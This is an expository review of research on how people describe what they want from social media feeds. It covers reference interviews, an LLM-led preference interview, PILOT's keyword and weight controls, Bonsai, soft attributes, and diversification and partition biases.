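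For a feed, this suggests first letting people describe what they want without help, then telling them that most first descriptions leave out about half of what people want, and only then offering headings such as tone, length, sources and things to avoid. Examples are riskier at the start because they can limit what people think of.

### How librarians ask

Librarians have long handled incomplete requests with the reference interview, a conversation to find out what a visitor needs before searching for it. Taylor (1967), in *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries*, studied the practice by interviewing librarians and information specialists, mostly at companies and research organisations. One described a request for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* that turned out to be for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another visitor asked whether a certain place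 existed but needed information on rat repellents.

Taylor describes four levels of need. It begins as a visceral need, a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to express. It becomes a conscious need when they can describe it to themselves, though in a rambling way, and a formalized need when they can state it clearly. The compromised need is what they ask for after adapting it to what they think the library can deliver. The librarian's skill is working backwards from this request to the need behind it. Our reader's "unbiased news" may also be a compromised need, a phrase they chose because it sounds like something a feed could provide.

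According to Taylor, librarians try to find out the subject, the purpose, something about the person, how the request fits the library's files, and what kind of answer would be acceptable. The purpose is probably the most important. Visitors often "cannot define what they want, but they can discuss why they need it", and explaining the purpose can help them see what they should have asked for. Giving reasons made students' ratings worse in the jam experiment, but they had to explain why they liked a taste, not what they would use information for.

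*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) used the librarian's insight to criticize the search engines of its day, which treated a query as a description of the ideal document and returned the closest match. People usually search because something is missing or doesn't fit in what they know, which the paper calls an anomalous state of knowledge. Asking them to specify the missing piece therefore requires knowledge they don't have. It is better to have them describe the problem and let the system work out what might help. The researchers interviewed 35 people about their problems and judged that closest-match search suited only two of them. They based this judgment on the form of each problem while designing a system, so it doesn't show that the alternative would have found better documents.

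Kilian, Elsweiler and Ruthven (2025) interviewed information clerks for *Right answers to wrong questions* and found that a request can be well formed and seem reasonable but still be the wrong one. A system that asks follow-up questions only when a request looks vague would miss these cases.

Popowski and colleagues point out a limit to the comparison with libraries. A person who needs a fact about rat repellents can tell when they have found it, but someone building a feed for entertainment may have no such test. What they want may also change during the conversation without anyone being able to say whether the new wish is better than the original.

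### An interview that builds a feed

Popowski and colleagues built a reference interview for feeds, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the interviewer. It starts from a description the person has already written and then covers three subjects in turn:

- *Purpose.* What should the feed do for the person, and how should they feel while using it? An interviewer might ask whether posts should mainly give practical advice, break news or offer analysis.
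- *Relevance.* Which neighbouring topics belong in the feed, and which would spoil it? Someone who likes astronomy may want other science too, but nothing about human biology.
- *Quality.* What makes one post on a topic better than another? This covers matters such as tone, depth and sensational claims.

The model asks one question at a time, usually with examples, and aims for two or three questions per stage. Unlike some other systems, it doesn't calculate which question would be most informative. After each answer, the person marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model moves to the next stage when the answers cover the current stage's goals, or when the person keeps saying they have no preference. At the end, the person can add or correct things both before and after the model writes the specification.

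The program uses the specification twice. For the relevance filter, the model writes a short paragraph naming the feed's broad topics and some adjacent ones, leaving out the finer conditions, and discards posts unrelated to them. The quality ranker then uses the full specification to score each remaining post from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It ignores likes, authors and how recent a post is.

One participant first asked for informative posts about current events and what was happening in "my community". When the interviewer asked which city or region that meant, the participant answered northeast Ohio and marked this as preferred. The final specification described a calm, neutral feed of current events in northeast Ohio. It favoured useful updates on the weather, the economy, new businesses, road work and community events, and included state or national news when the local effect was clear.

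The participant then compared the interview feed with one made from the original description. The interview feed seemed more relevant and less political, and the participant liked its local focus. The other feed had more weather alerts that didn't apply. A filter that checks only whether a post is about weather could let through a storm warning for Florida, but a ranker whose instructions mention Ohio could score it low.

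This participant presumably had a preference for northeast Ohio before the interview. People can say "my community" to their neighbours without naming it, and the participant seems to have written the request in the same way. The road work is harder to classify because it may have been a long-standing interest or a suggestion that sounded sensible at the time. Popowski and colleagues report that participants often repeated the interviewer's examples, sometimes by copying and pasting them.

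### Better feeds and stricter judges

The experiment had 400 participants, all regular Twitter users in the United States. Everyone first received minimal instructions and wrote a description of a feed. Half then went through the interview. The other half wrote a second description by themselves, using written advice that addressed much the same subjects as the interview, including the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. Each person then saw the feeds from their first and second descriptions side by side, in random order, and rated the top twenty posts in each.

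Among people who were interviewed, 48% preferred the interview feed, 29% the feed from their first description, and 23% had no preference. Written advice made almost no difference. Among people who received it, 33% preferred the second feed, 28% the first, and 37% had no preference. The difference between the two groups was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.028).

Ratings of single posts showed a similar pattern. Among interviewed participants, the share of posts they liked rose from 50% in their first feed to 56% in the interview feed, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. The written advice produced no reliable improvement. The interview improved the feed, but participants still liked only slightly more than half of the posts.

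Participants also filled in a standard workload questionnaire while they waited for their feeds. On scales from 0 to 20, interviewed participants felt less time pressure than those who wrote a second description alone (2.8 against 3.9), less frustration (3.4 against 4.0) and more successful (17.1 against 15.1). The two groups reported about the same mental demand and effort. The interview took longer, and a minority complained about waiting for the model to reply. Nobody had seen their feed yet, so the higher success score reflects confidence in the description and does not measure how good the feeds were. Writing a second description of the same feed may itself have been irritating.

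The interview seems to have made people harder to please. People who were interviewed rated all feeds lower, including the one from their own first description. Popowski and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a statistical model that puts all the ratings on one scale. With the interviewed group's first feed set at 0, its interview feed scored 0.25, and the other group's first and second feeds scored 0.31 and about 0.37. On this measure, people who weren't interviewed were at least as pleased with their feeds as people who were.

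Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted, so they judged posts more strictly. If so, the feeds improved, but people's standards rose by about as much. Someone who wants a feed that serves a purpose may consider this a good trade. A platform that measures success by average satisfaction might conclude that the interview achieved nothing, unless the platform also had people compare the two feeds directly.

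### When a description says too much

Nearly three in ten interviewed participants preferred the feed from their first, shorter description. Many of them found the interview feed too narrow. One called it "extremely repetitive", and others found the first feed broader or more balanced. The interview couldn't have fixed this by asking about balance, because its instructions restricted the model to the text of single posts and the ranker scored each post separately.

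Other participants received posts that had little to do with what they had asked for. One had requested *Star Wars* content in both descriptions but got more of it from the short one. This can happen because minor preferences can together outweigh the main one. If a description contains one essential preference and nine minor ones, a post that satisfies only the essential one may score lower than an off-topic post that satisfies most of the others. A short description avoids this problem because it contains only what came to mind first, which is often what matters most.

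The importance ratings were supposed to prevent this, but the written specification didn't always reflect them. When asked which sports to cover, one participant named three American leagues and mixed martial arts, and marked the answer as "preferred". The specification required the ranker to avoid all other sports unless a post was clearly tied to those named. This participant was pleased, because the first feed had been mostly about soccer, but someone who meant the list as a rough guide would also have lost posts about other sports, such as tennis results.

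Popowski and colleagues had encountered the problem in a preliminary study with 102 people. There, 40% of interviewed participants preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the first one, although they rated the interview feed's posts higher. One person had asked for positive posts that would help them learn and grow, but ended up with 170 words that focused on high fashion, and preferred the first feed because it was more positive. The researchers then added the importance ratings, told the interviewer to help people broaden feeds that were becoming too specific, and had it suggest only kinds of posts that are common on social media. These changes may partly explain the main study's better result, but the two studies also differed in other ways, so it isn't clear how much each change helped.

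Overspecification also limits what designers can borrow from Bond and colleagues. Someone choosing an internship can list nine more objectives and then decide that six of them hardly matter, but a ranker may act on all nine. An interview for a feed therefore has to recover what people forgot without turning every passing opinion into a rule, and it has to make "I don't mind" an easy answer. In the preliminary study, Popowski and colleagues noticed that many of the people who preferred the interview feed had been good at telling the interviewer when they had no preference.

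A feed builder could also check a description against the available posts. If only four posts meet all of a reader's conditions, the interviewer could show them and ask which condition to relax. The version in the study had no such check, so it could encourage people to ask for posts the collection didn't contain.

### The questions or the write-up?

The comparison with written advice shows that telling people what to think about wasn't enough, but the interview questions may not explain the difference, because the interview group also got help with writing. A language model turned their answers into a long specification with a scoring guide, which a language model then used to rank the posts. In the other group, the ranker used whatever people had typed. A model may follow a detailed scoring guide more reliably than two loose sentences.

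The Ohio feed suggests that the questions helped, since no model could have guessed the region from "my community". The stricter ratings suggest that the interview affected the participants as well as the text passed to the ranker. Neither observation shows how much of the improvement came from the questions. To find out, researchers could add two groups to the experiment. One would answer the interviewer's questions and then write a description without help. The other would write a short description that a model expands without asking anything. If the second group liked its feeds as much as the interviewed participants did, most people could skip the interview.

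The written-advice group was also a weaker comparison than it sounds. These participants had just described the same feed, and many changed their descriptions so little that they could hardly tell the results apart. Bond and colleagues also saw little change when they only invited people to review a list. For a fairer test of the interview, researchers could warn a comparison group that their first description probably leaves out half of what matters to them, then ask for a specific number of additions. This would take almost no effort, but nobody has yet compared it with the interview.

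Everyone wrote the plain description first, so the interview always built on an earlier attempt. Both groups followed this order, so practice alone can't explain the difference between them. But the study didn't test how the interview would work for someone who hadn't written a description first. Participants may also have recognised the feed they had spent longer on and favoured it for that reason.

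The posts came from a fixed collection of up to 20,000 from Bluesky, a social network that lets people build their own feeds, and a few participants got empty feeds. A larger supply would probably help detailed descriptions most, so the study may understate what the interview can do on a busy platform. The single session could also have led the study to overstate the interview's benefits, because people judged their feeds within minutes of describing them, and some of their finer preferences may not have lasted until the following week. The study did not compare the interview feed with the feeds people normally use.

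Popowski and colleagues offer two ideas from psychology to explain why people's first descriptions leave out so much. One is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step. The other is the planning fallacy, in which people plan for things going well and overlook what could go wrong. Both fit the examples, since a person may think "funny posts" is a complete instruction until someone asks whether sarcasm counts, and people imagining a good feed rarely think of the advertising links in it.

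The experiment didn't test either idea. If the illusion of explanatory depth is at work, people should be confident in their first description and become less so when they have to say how it applies to particular posts, even if nobody suggests anything new. If the planning fallacy is the cause, people should forget what they want to exclude more often than what they want to include. Researchers could check this with a master list of both, as in the MBA studies. The Ohio participant fits neither explanation very well, since that request may have been incomplete only because it was written as if to someone who lived nearby.

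## Turning a reason into a rule: buttons, keywords, weights and plain language

An interview can help people work out and remember what they want, but they still have to enter it through whatever controls the feed provides. Suppose our news reader is certain that they want no opinion pieces. The settings offer a "show less" button and a box for muted words. The button applies to one post and doesn't record why the reader pressed it. Muting "opinion" would remove a news report about public opinion and let through most columns, because they are rarely labelled as opinion. A participant in a study by Goyal and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted more opinion writing, and realised that opinion pieces aren't labelled as such.

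### Many words for one thing

Designers faced a version of this problem when people had to type the right word to make a computer do anything. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%. A single keyword, however sensible, will therefore miss most people's first attempts. The remedy was to accept many words for the same thing. Long lists of alternative terms raised success rates three- to fivefold, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the blogger Durusau.

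To write a keyword rule for a feed, the user has to guess which words strangers will use in their posts. One of Goyal and colleagues' participants typed "sci-fi" and then its other spellings. A later version of their system, PILOT, suggested such variants and kept them together in one rule. Synonyms work for science fiction because posts about it usually name it, but they help much less with opinion pieces, sarcasm or alarmism, because writers seldom label their posts that way.

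### Filters for certainty, weights for degree

PILOT is a modified version of the Bluesky app in which people can change a feed while reading it. They choose sources, write filters that include or exclude posts, and can sort what remains by a priority score:

priority = −g × ln(2 + age in hours) + sum of the weights the post matches

The number g controls how quickly posts sink as they age, so it also affects how much difference a keyword's weight makes. If a user gives "climate" a weight of +2, every post containing the word gains two points. At the "Balanced" setting of a later version (g = 1.8), a post from an hour ago starts at about −2.0 and one from yesterday at about −5.9, so yesterday's post needs a weight of nearly +4 to catch up. At the "Timeless" setting (g = 0.5), it needs slightly more than +1. A weight of +2 therefore lifts yesterday's climate post above an hour-old post without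 the word at "Timeless", but not at "Balanced".

In their first study, Goyal and colleagues gave seven people about an hour each to build feeds on topics they cared about. They could set filters and weights only for authors and keywords. They used filters when they were certain and weights when they wanted somewhat more or less of something. One participant relied almost entirely on weights because they feared filtering out something good, while another used filters almost like a search engine.

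People tended to plan their inclusion filters but add exclusions when they saw posts they didn't want. One participant narrowed a science feed to posts containing "education", then added "student" and found relevant posts they hadn't expected. Another came across posts about generative AI and immediately excluded "AI" and "GPT". For exclusions like this, participants nearly always clicked the unwanted word or author in the post, so they didn't have to think of a term.

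Clicking on a word doesn't help when no word in the post is the problem. A participant who wanted less politics couldn't find keywords that captured it, so they lowered the priority of certain authors instead, which would also push down those authors' posts on other topics. Another kept seeing posts in a language they couldn't read. They had the right control, which was removing a source, but didn't know which source was responsible. They guessed, removed one, saw no change, and moved on.

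### Three sets of controls

For the second study, Goyal and colleagues expanded PILOT and compared three versions of it. Ten people, two of whom had been in the first study, tried all three in a session of about 75 minutes. Each person started every round with the same five sources, and the ranking method stayed the same, so the versions differed in how people could express themselves and what they could see of the result.

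The simplest version had four buttons on each post, ranging from "prefer" to "rarely show". The middle version added keyword and author filters, a visible list of the user's preferences, and a box for requests in plain language. The full version added topic labels on posts, matching by meaning, numeric weights, explanations of why a post appeared, and a history that let users restore an earlier state.

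When someone pressed a button, PILOT inferred which topics they were reacting to. Eight of the ten participants reacted at least once to something other than the topic. One marked a post down because they didn't trust its source. Another pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and PILOT recorded a dislike of art and design. A third wanted announcements of academic papers, but PILOT recorded a preference for neuroscience and cognition. For seven people, PILOT also sometimes found the right topic but made it too broad or too narrow.

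Some participants knowingly gave a misleading answer to get the result they wanted. One pressed "prefer" on a post they didn't care about because they wanted more from that publication. Three wanted to say that the current amount was fine, but no button meant that. If PILOT inferred the wrong preference, users of this version could only press more buttons and hope the pattern became clearer.

The middle version used written rules, so people could state a wish without waiting for a suitable post. If they wrote a sentence, a language model turned it into proposed rules. It was supposed to treat "less football" as a negative weight, "no football" as an exclusion and "only football" as an inclusion filter. The user chose which proposals to accept, and the model never ranked posts itself.

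Seven people found literal matching too limited. One asked for academic papers and got the keyword "academic", which they said "just rephrased what I wrote". Another wanted research from one area of physics and pointed out that no paper in that area would contain the words "quantum physics". A broader keyword would have brought in posts that merely mentioned the subject, and a narrower one would have missed most of what they wanted.

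Users of this version could edit, pause or delete a rule, but they couldn't see what it had done to the feed. They had to keep scrolling to find out whether a filter was catching too much or nothing.

*Topic labels and matching by meaning.* The most useful addition in the full version was clickable labels showing each post's topics and keywords, which let users point at the part they were reacting to. For a post labelled "Elon Musk" and "podcasts", one participant wanted more of one topic and less of the other, which a button press on the whole post couldn't have expressed.

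A language model labeled each post with up to five short topic tags. When a user wrote a rule about a topic, PILOT first looked for posts with that exact tag. If there were none, it looked for tags unusually close in meaning to the user's term. It required a closer match to exclude a post than to include one. Users can see and correct an overly broad inclusion rule, but they don't notice the posts that an overly broad exclusion rule removes.

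One participant excluded a dietary term as a keyword, which emptied their feed because it removed useful posts that only mentioned the word. Switching the rule to match by meaning brought the posts back. They wanted to choose the kind of matching for each rule, since they wanted to remove some topics entirely and only reduce others.

Even with the full version, participants had no direct way to ask for trustworthy sources, a genre such as opinion writing, or more variety across the whole feed.

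### Why more controls could feel like less work

After each version, participants said how far they agreed with several statements. The table shows how many of the ten agreed.

| Statement | Buttons | Written rules | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could predict what a change would do | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I trusted the tool to interpret me correctly | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| The controls got in the way of reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

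With only ten participants, small differences here don't mean much, but the participants' explanations are useful. Goyal and colleagues had expected effort to rise with the number of controls, yet four people found a version with fewer controls more demanding than one with more. One said the middle version seemed likely to give them the right content, but they then had to correct it by hand, while clicking a label in the full version took little effort and changed a lot. Another spent longer on the full version but found it less effort because they could be so direct. Not knowing whether an action would work seems to have tired people most.

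The source of that uncertainty differed by version. With buttons, people didn't know what a press meant, and with written rules, they didn't know what a rule would match. In the full version, they could see every rule but didn't know how the rules would combine.

Participants disagreed about numeric weights. One complained about having to calibrate the weights, which they thought the system should do. The same participant had just set a weight without reading the number, and another picked a value at random. This is understandable, since under the priority formula nobody can tell what +2 will do without knowing how old the competing posts are. But other participants missed the weights when they moved to a version without them. One explained that pressing plus or minus was easier than coming up with a word. People who dislike estimating quantities will want different controls from people who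 dislike finding words.

People noticed mistakes mainly by reading the feed. In the six cases that Goyal and colleagues describe, PILOT had moved in the right direction but gone too far. For example, someone who preferred a handful of food posts got a feed full of food. To fix such problems, five people edited their list of rules, four reset it or went back to an earlier state, and three told the language model what it had got wrong. Others knew how to fix the problem but didn't think it was worth the trouble.

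Users could also lose trust in PILOT because of their own mistakes. One participant pressed "rarely show" on the wrong post, then saw the post they had meant to demote come back. They said they would tolerate this about twice more before giving up. A brief message naming the post they had demoted might have prevented the misunderstanding, although half the participants treated PILOT's existing messages as notifications to dismiss.

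The study can't establish which version is best. Everyone used the buttons first, then five people tried written rules before the full version and five tried the full version before written rules. Seven of the ten preferred whichever of these two they tried first, including three of the five who tried written rules first and four of the five who tried the full version first. Goyal and colleagues suggest that losing features may bother people more than gaining them pleases them. Across both studies, all but three participants worked or studied in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so they were probably more comfortable than most people with filters and weights. Nobody used PILOT for long enough to show whether they would keep adjusting a feed at home.

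### Preference debt

No participant wanted just one kind of control. Six set a general direction with the broader controls, then used the buttons to trim the results while scrolling. Several kept filters for things they never wanted to see. Some wrote a sentence first to avoid thinking of keywords, while others tried sentences only after the other controls had failed.

Seven people expected to press buttons constantly but open their list of preferences only every week or two. One person predicted that their quick reactions would gradually make the feed worse and that they would have to repair it every couple of days. Goyal and colleagues call this accumulated work *preference debt*. Each reaction takes a second, but it may create a rule that is too broad, never matches anything or conflicts with another rule.

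Debt can build up even when every rule is reasonable. PILOT adds up all the weights that a post matches. If our reader gives +1 to "economy", "inflation" and "interest rates" on three different days, a post that matches all three gains three points. The reader wanted a little more of each topic but may end up with a feed dominated by posts about central banks.

The full version of PILOT helped people find such problems by showing how many posts each rule affected and which rules mattered most. One participant discovered that a filter matched nothing, and said that without that information people "just start piling on filters". Another cleaned up the existing rules before adding any, reasoning that new preferences would only add confusion if the old ones were wrong. The evidence for preference debt comes from what people predicted and did within a single session, so nobody yet knows how quickly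 the debt builds up in ordinary use.

### The gulf of envisioning

Plain language lets people ask for anything they can describe instead of looking for the right control, but they have to know what a good description would contain. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* starts from two difficulties that Donald Norman identified in the 1980s. People may not know how to make a system do what they want (the gulf of execution), or they may not understand what it has done (the gulf of evaluation). In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) add an earlier difficulty, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a person's initial intention and a request that anticipates what a language model can do with it.

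Their example is a toast for a retirement party. "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce something usable but generic. A better request would say that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring, and that the toast should last five minutes, be warm and funny, and mention golf. People writing the toast themselves would make these choices along the way, but people who ask a model for it have to foresee them without doing the work that would normally bring them up. Explaining how to make a sandwich without making one is similarly hard.

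Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps:

- *Capability.* The person doesn't know how to set up the task so that the model can do it.
- *Instruction.* The person doesn't know how to word the request, and small changes in wording can alter the result.
- *Intentionality.* The person hasn't worked out what the result should be like, so they have little to judge it against.

Trial and error is less reliable than it sounds, because someone who sees a draft before forming their own idea may become attached to it and make only small corrections. Few people have picked posts for a feed by hand, so a reader who asks for "unbiased news" may have trouble telling whether the first result could be much better.

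Subramonyam and colleagues base their account on existing research about thinking and problem-solving. They apply it to three existing tools for different kinds of task, including ChatGPT for writing, but do not measure how much each gap contributes. Models have improved much since then, so exact wording probably matters less, but users still have to say which friend is retiring. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf as a core challenge and notes that people routinely leave necessary detail out of their requests.

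### From a sentence to a feed

Bonsai is a system that builds Bluesky feeds from written goals, which can be as short as a sentence. Suppose our reader writes "calm, factual US news, no opinion pieces". According to *Bonsai*, the system handles such a request in four steps.

In the planning step, a language model suggests accounts, existing feeds, lists and search terms to draw on. It also splits the request into things to include and things to limit, each with a strength such as "strongly preferred" or "never show". The reader can edit all of this.

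*Sourcing.* Bonsai first collects posts from the past 96 hours, up to 100 from each source, and then looks for new ones every half hour.

*Curating.* A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the written preferences. Strongly preferred posts score 8 to 10, posts the user wants to see less often score 1 or 2, and Bonsai removes posts that score 0.

Bonsai ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, gives each post points for its place in each ranking, and combines the points. Popularity is likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies. The user chooses how much each ranking counts by selecting a setting such as "Focused" or "Trending". The user's sentence affects only the relevance ranking, so a mediocre match can still rise in a "Trending" feed because other people shared it.

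Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and were interviewed before and after. Many of their requests would have been hard to enter as keywords. Of the 36 feeds they built, 23 specified a format, such as posts with links to code, and 12 set standards of quality or engagement. One participant followed researchers who also posted about politics. Muting 30 words on Bluesky had not kept the politics out, but Bonsai showed the research posts and left out the political ones. Another participant, who had built feeds with older tools, estimated that work that used to take hours now took five minutes.

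Some participants struggled to put what they wanted into words. One wanted fewer posts in which someone recommends a tool, but couldn't define these posts, which weren't quite advertisements. Another struggled to describe their own sense of humour. A third compared the problem to a judge's remark that he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. For wishes like these, pointing at examples may be easier than writing a description.

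Other people knew how to say what they wanted but were reluctant to say it. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. A participant who worked on language technology hesitated over every instruction because they doubted the model could follow it.

Bonsai also couldn't carry out some clear requests. One participant asked for local users and for accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no location data and couldn't search the participant's network that way, but it still offered suggestions. The feed felt overwhelming and full of strangers, so the participant gave up on it and made one about zines. This is an example of the capability gap, which better wording wouldn't have closed. A message saying that Bonsai couldn't search by location would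 have spared the participant the attempt.

Four of the 15 people put in substantial work and thought it worthwhile, and five made few changes and were content. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either stopped using it or started a different one.

Separately, seven people compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the written instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant, and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded. These ratings measure how well the system followed the text. They don't show whether the text captured what its author wanted, which was the difficulty for the participants trying to describe tool posts and a particular sense of humour. Fourteen of the 15 participants were academics, so they were probably more used than most people to putting fine distinctions into writing.

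### Is "light-hearted" specific enough?

If our reader asks for light-hearted posts, a model could look for jokes, a cheerful tone, or no bad news. Researchers call a property like this a *soft attribute*, because its meaning depends on the person and no field in the data records it. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how soft a description is, so that a system can detect when to ask for more detail.

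They define softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations. To test this definition, they used 50 descriptions of school essays, ranging from "an essay should include an introduction, a body, and a conclusion" to much vaguer qualities. People wrote how they would judge each description, and other people rated its softness. The analysis covered 62 participants. Descriptions that people interpreted in more ways received higher softness ratings (a correlation of 0.73). But individual raters often disagreed, so the averages are more reliable than any one person's rating.

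The automatic measure imitates this experiment. A language model writes ten short procedures for checking whether a text fits the description. The program then compares their meanings and calculates how many effectively different procedures there are, from one if all ten are the same to ten if they have nothing in common. It converts this number to a score from 0 to 100. The scores correlated fairly well with people's average ratings (0.74).

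Holter and colleagues built the measure into AttriFy, a system that turns descriptions into small computer programs that score texts. When the measure is 65 or above, AttriFy asks a clarifying question before it writes any programs. Between 30 and 65, it proposes programs and then asks for more detail. At 30 or below, it proposes programs and invites the user to add something or change the subject. The researchers set these thresholds using essay descriptions, so a feed would probably need its own.

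A low score means a description has few interpretations, not that it has the right one. "Contains at least two laughing emojis" would probably score low, but it's a poor definition of "light-hearted".

In the main evaluation, 32 people spent 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that wrote programs after every message, using a different collection of essays for each. They rated both highly for helping them express what they meant, with no statistically significant differences, and reported about the same effort. For a similar task, 16 would choose the chatbot, 12 would choose AttriFy and four had no preference. The order of use mattered more than the tool, since 20 of the 28 with a preference picked the one they had used second.

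AttriFy produced a less repetitive set of programs. Users accepted an average of 7.8 programs with 0.8 near-duplicates, compared with 10.2 programs and 2.1 near-duplicates from the chatbot. But AttriFy's questions didn't reliably make descriptions more precise. Measured softness rose after 85 answers and fell after 89. One participant explained that strong reasoning meant empirical evidence, then credible sources, then a proper integration of the findings, and the softness score rose from 39 to 62. Each answer helped a human reader better understand what the participant wanted, but it also added something that a program could check in several ways.

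Questions could also lead people away from what they cared about. One participant said AttriFy got stuck on whether they preferred ambiguity or a tidy ending, which didn't interest them at all. Another felt that its repeated requests to define a good essay showed it lacked taste.

Literal words were again a problem in the programs. Holter and colleagues ran them on 200 essays and found that 63% of the programs relied on fixed word lists and another 26% on surface statistics. For 38% of the programs, more than half of the essays scored zero. Yet with either tool, users had accepted about nine in ten of the programs they were offered. They could read a description of each program and see its scores in a table, but many may have approved an idea that sounded right without checking how the program applied it. Holter and colleagues suggest also showing people how their wishes would rank the essays.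 Someone who asks for plenty of adjectives might change their mind after reading the essays that rank highest.

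## Why the mix of a whole feed is hard to specify

Even a reader who could describe every kind of post they like might end up with a feed they dislike. In the second PILOT study, six of the ten participants wanted more variety, more balance or an occasional unfamiliar post, and Goyal and colleagues report that none of the six could ask for this directly. The filters, weights and written requests all acted on particular kinds of post. One participant said the only way to ask for diversity was to add more keywords, and would have preferred the system to provide it automatically. Another liked having "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

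Ratings of single posts can't express these wishes, because the value of a post depends on the posts around it. Our news reader might love a clear summary of an interest-rate decision but have no use for a fifth, even if it is just as calm and well sourced. A mild joke may be welcome after six grim reports. To specify a mix, the reader has to imagine how a whole sequence would feel and then turn that feeling into proportions, and people make predictable mistakes at both steps.

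### Planning for more variety than you will want

In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Simonson, 1990), students chose snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one each day. *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference* (Simonson and Winer, 1992) found a similar pattern in yogurt sales records. When people bought more pots at once, they were more likely to include flavours they didn't usually buy.

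Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, repeated the snack experiment with 378 students and a week between snacks. Of the students who planned ahead, 45% chose three different snacks, compared with 8% of those who chose week by week. If planners were hedging because they didn't know the snacks, tasting them first should have reduced the variety they chose, but it made no difference. Reminding the weekly choosers what they had eaten before didn't increase their variety, so forgetting didn't explain the gap either.

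When the planned snacks arrived, the researchers asked students whether they would rather have something else. Of the 37 who wanted to change at least one choice, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned.

Read and Loewenstein give two main reasons. First, choices made together look like a package, and taking some of each is an easy rule for filling a package. Second, people imagine the snacks closer together than they will be, so they expect to get bored. Planners who picked two of one snack and one of another put the single one in the middle 65% of the time, compared with 28% for people choosing week by week. In another experiment, people imagined choosing snacks for three consecutive days and then for three consecutive weeks, and the average number of different snacks fell from 2.32 to 1.90. Those asked about weeks first chose 2.17, so participants seem to have taken the longer gap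 into account mainly when something drew their attention to it.

This makes the snack results harder to apply to feeds. Posts in one session arrive seconds apart, so a reader could well get bored and may be right to plan for variety. The bias is more likely to affect standing rules. A reader who asks for some science every day is planning across days, like the students, and may find that news alone would have been fine on most days.

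### Equal shares of whatever is on the list

People tend to divide things equally among the options they are given, so the result depends on how the options are grouped. An employee offered domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds may put a third of their pension in each, leaving two-thirds in stocks. If the list is stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds, the same employee may end up with two-thirds in bonds. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

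Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that the way options were grouped affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over time and chose from menus. Williams and colleagues (2020) add choices of wine to these examples. The effect isn't universal. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three experiments in which 300 participants chose sweets that the researchers had sorted into bowls, and found no clear sign that the sorting mattered. Fox and colleagues had found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences, which may explain the result, since most people know which sweets they like.

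Few people have that kind of knowledge about the percentages in their feed. A panel with sliders for "news" and "hobbies" may lead our reader to ask for half news, while one with sliders for "politics", "economy", "world" and "hobbies" may lead them to ask for three-quarters. A designer could test for this by having the same person use both panels and showing them any difference between their two answers.

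### Is the planner or the consumer mistaken?

People also make more high-minded choices when they plan a mix in advance. Read, Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman studied this with films in 1999. According to the reference entry *Diversification bias*, they found that people who choose several things at once usually take more "virtues", such as highbrow films, than people who choose one at a time. In 2009, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found a related pattern in the records of an online DVD rental company. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films.

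One response is to trust the choices people make while watching. The evidence for this is fairly good for variety among things people like for the same reasons. In *Which Is Better* (2001), Read and colleagues had people choose pairs of audio tracks to hear one after the other. People liked the less varied pairs most, but they were more likely to pick varied pairs when they chose both tracks together. Those who chose both together had apparently given up some enjoyment for variety they didn't need.

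How much people enjoy a feed at the time may not be enough to judge its mix. In *A Variety of Effects*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) note that people keep choosing things they like less for the sake of variety, even though they enjoy them less. But their reanalysis of earlier experiments suggests that people may remember varied sequences more fondly. A reader could therefore enjoy a mixed feed slightly less tonight but be happier next week to have read it.

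The planner has a stronger case with documentaries, because much of the benefit of learning comes later. In the rental data, the gap between the two kinds of film shrank as customers gained experience, but this could mean either that they got better at watching documentaries or that they stopped ordering ones they would never watch.

It would help if a feed asked the reader at several different times. If our reader skips the science posts tonight and doesn't miss them a week later, the plan to read them was probably wrong. But if the reader later wishes they had read them, the plan deserves more weight than the skipping. I expect the answer to vary by topic.

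### How sorting by score crowds out smaller interests

Even with an exact description of the mix a reader wants, a platform could fail to deliver it, because sorting posts by score doesn't account for proportions. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a Netflix viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If the system has no other information, its best guess for each slot is romance. Recommending ten romance films would be right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the viewer's history would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%).

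Knowing more about each film doesn't necessarily help. In the film ratings Steck examined, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. This viewer chooses romance 70% of the time and action 30%, which makes romance about 2.33 times as likely, so even the tenth romance film scores higher than the top action film. Even with correct scores for every film, the top ten contains no action films.

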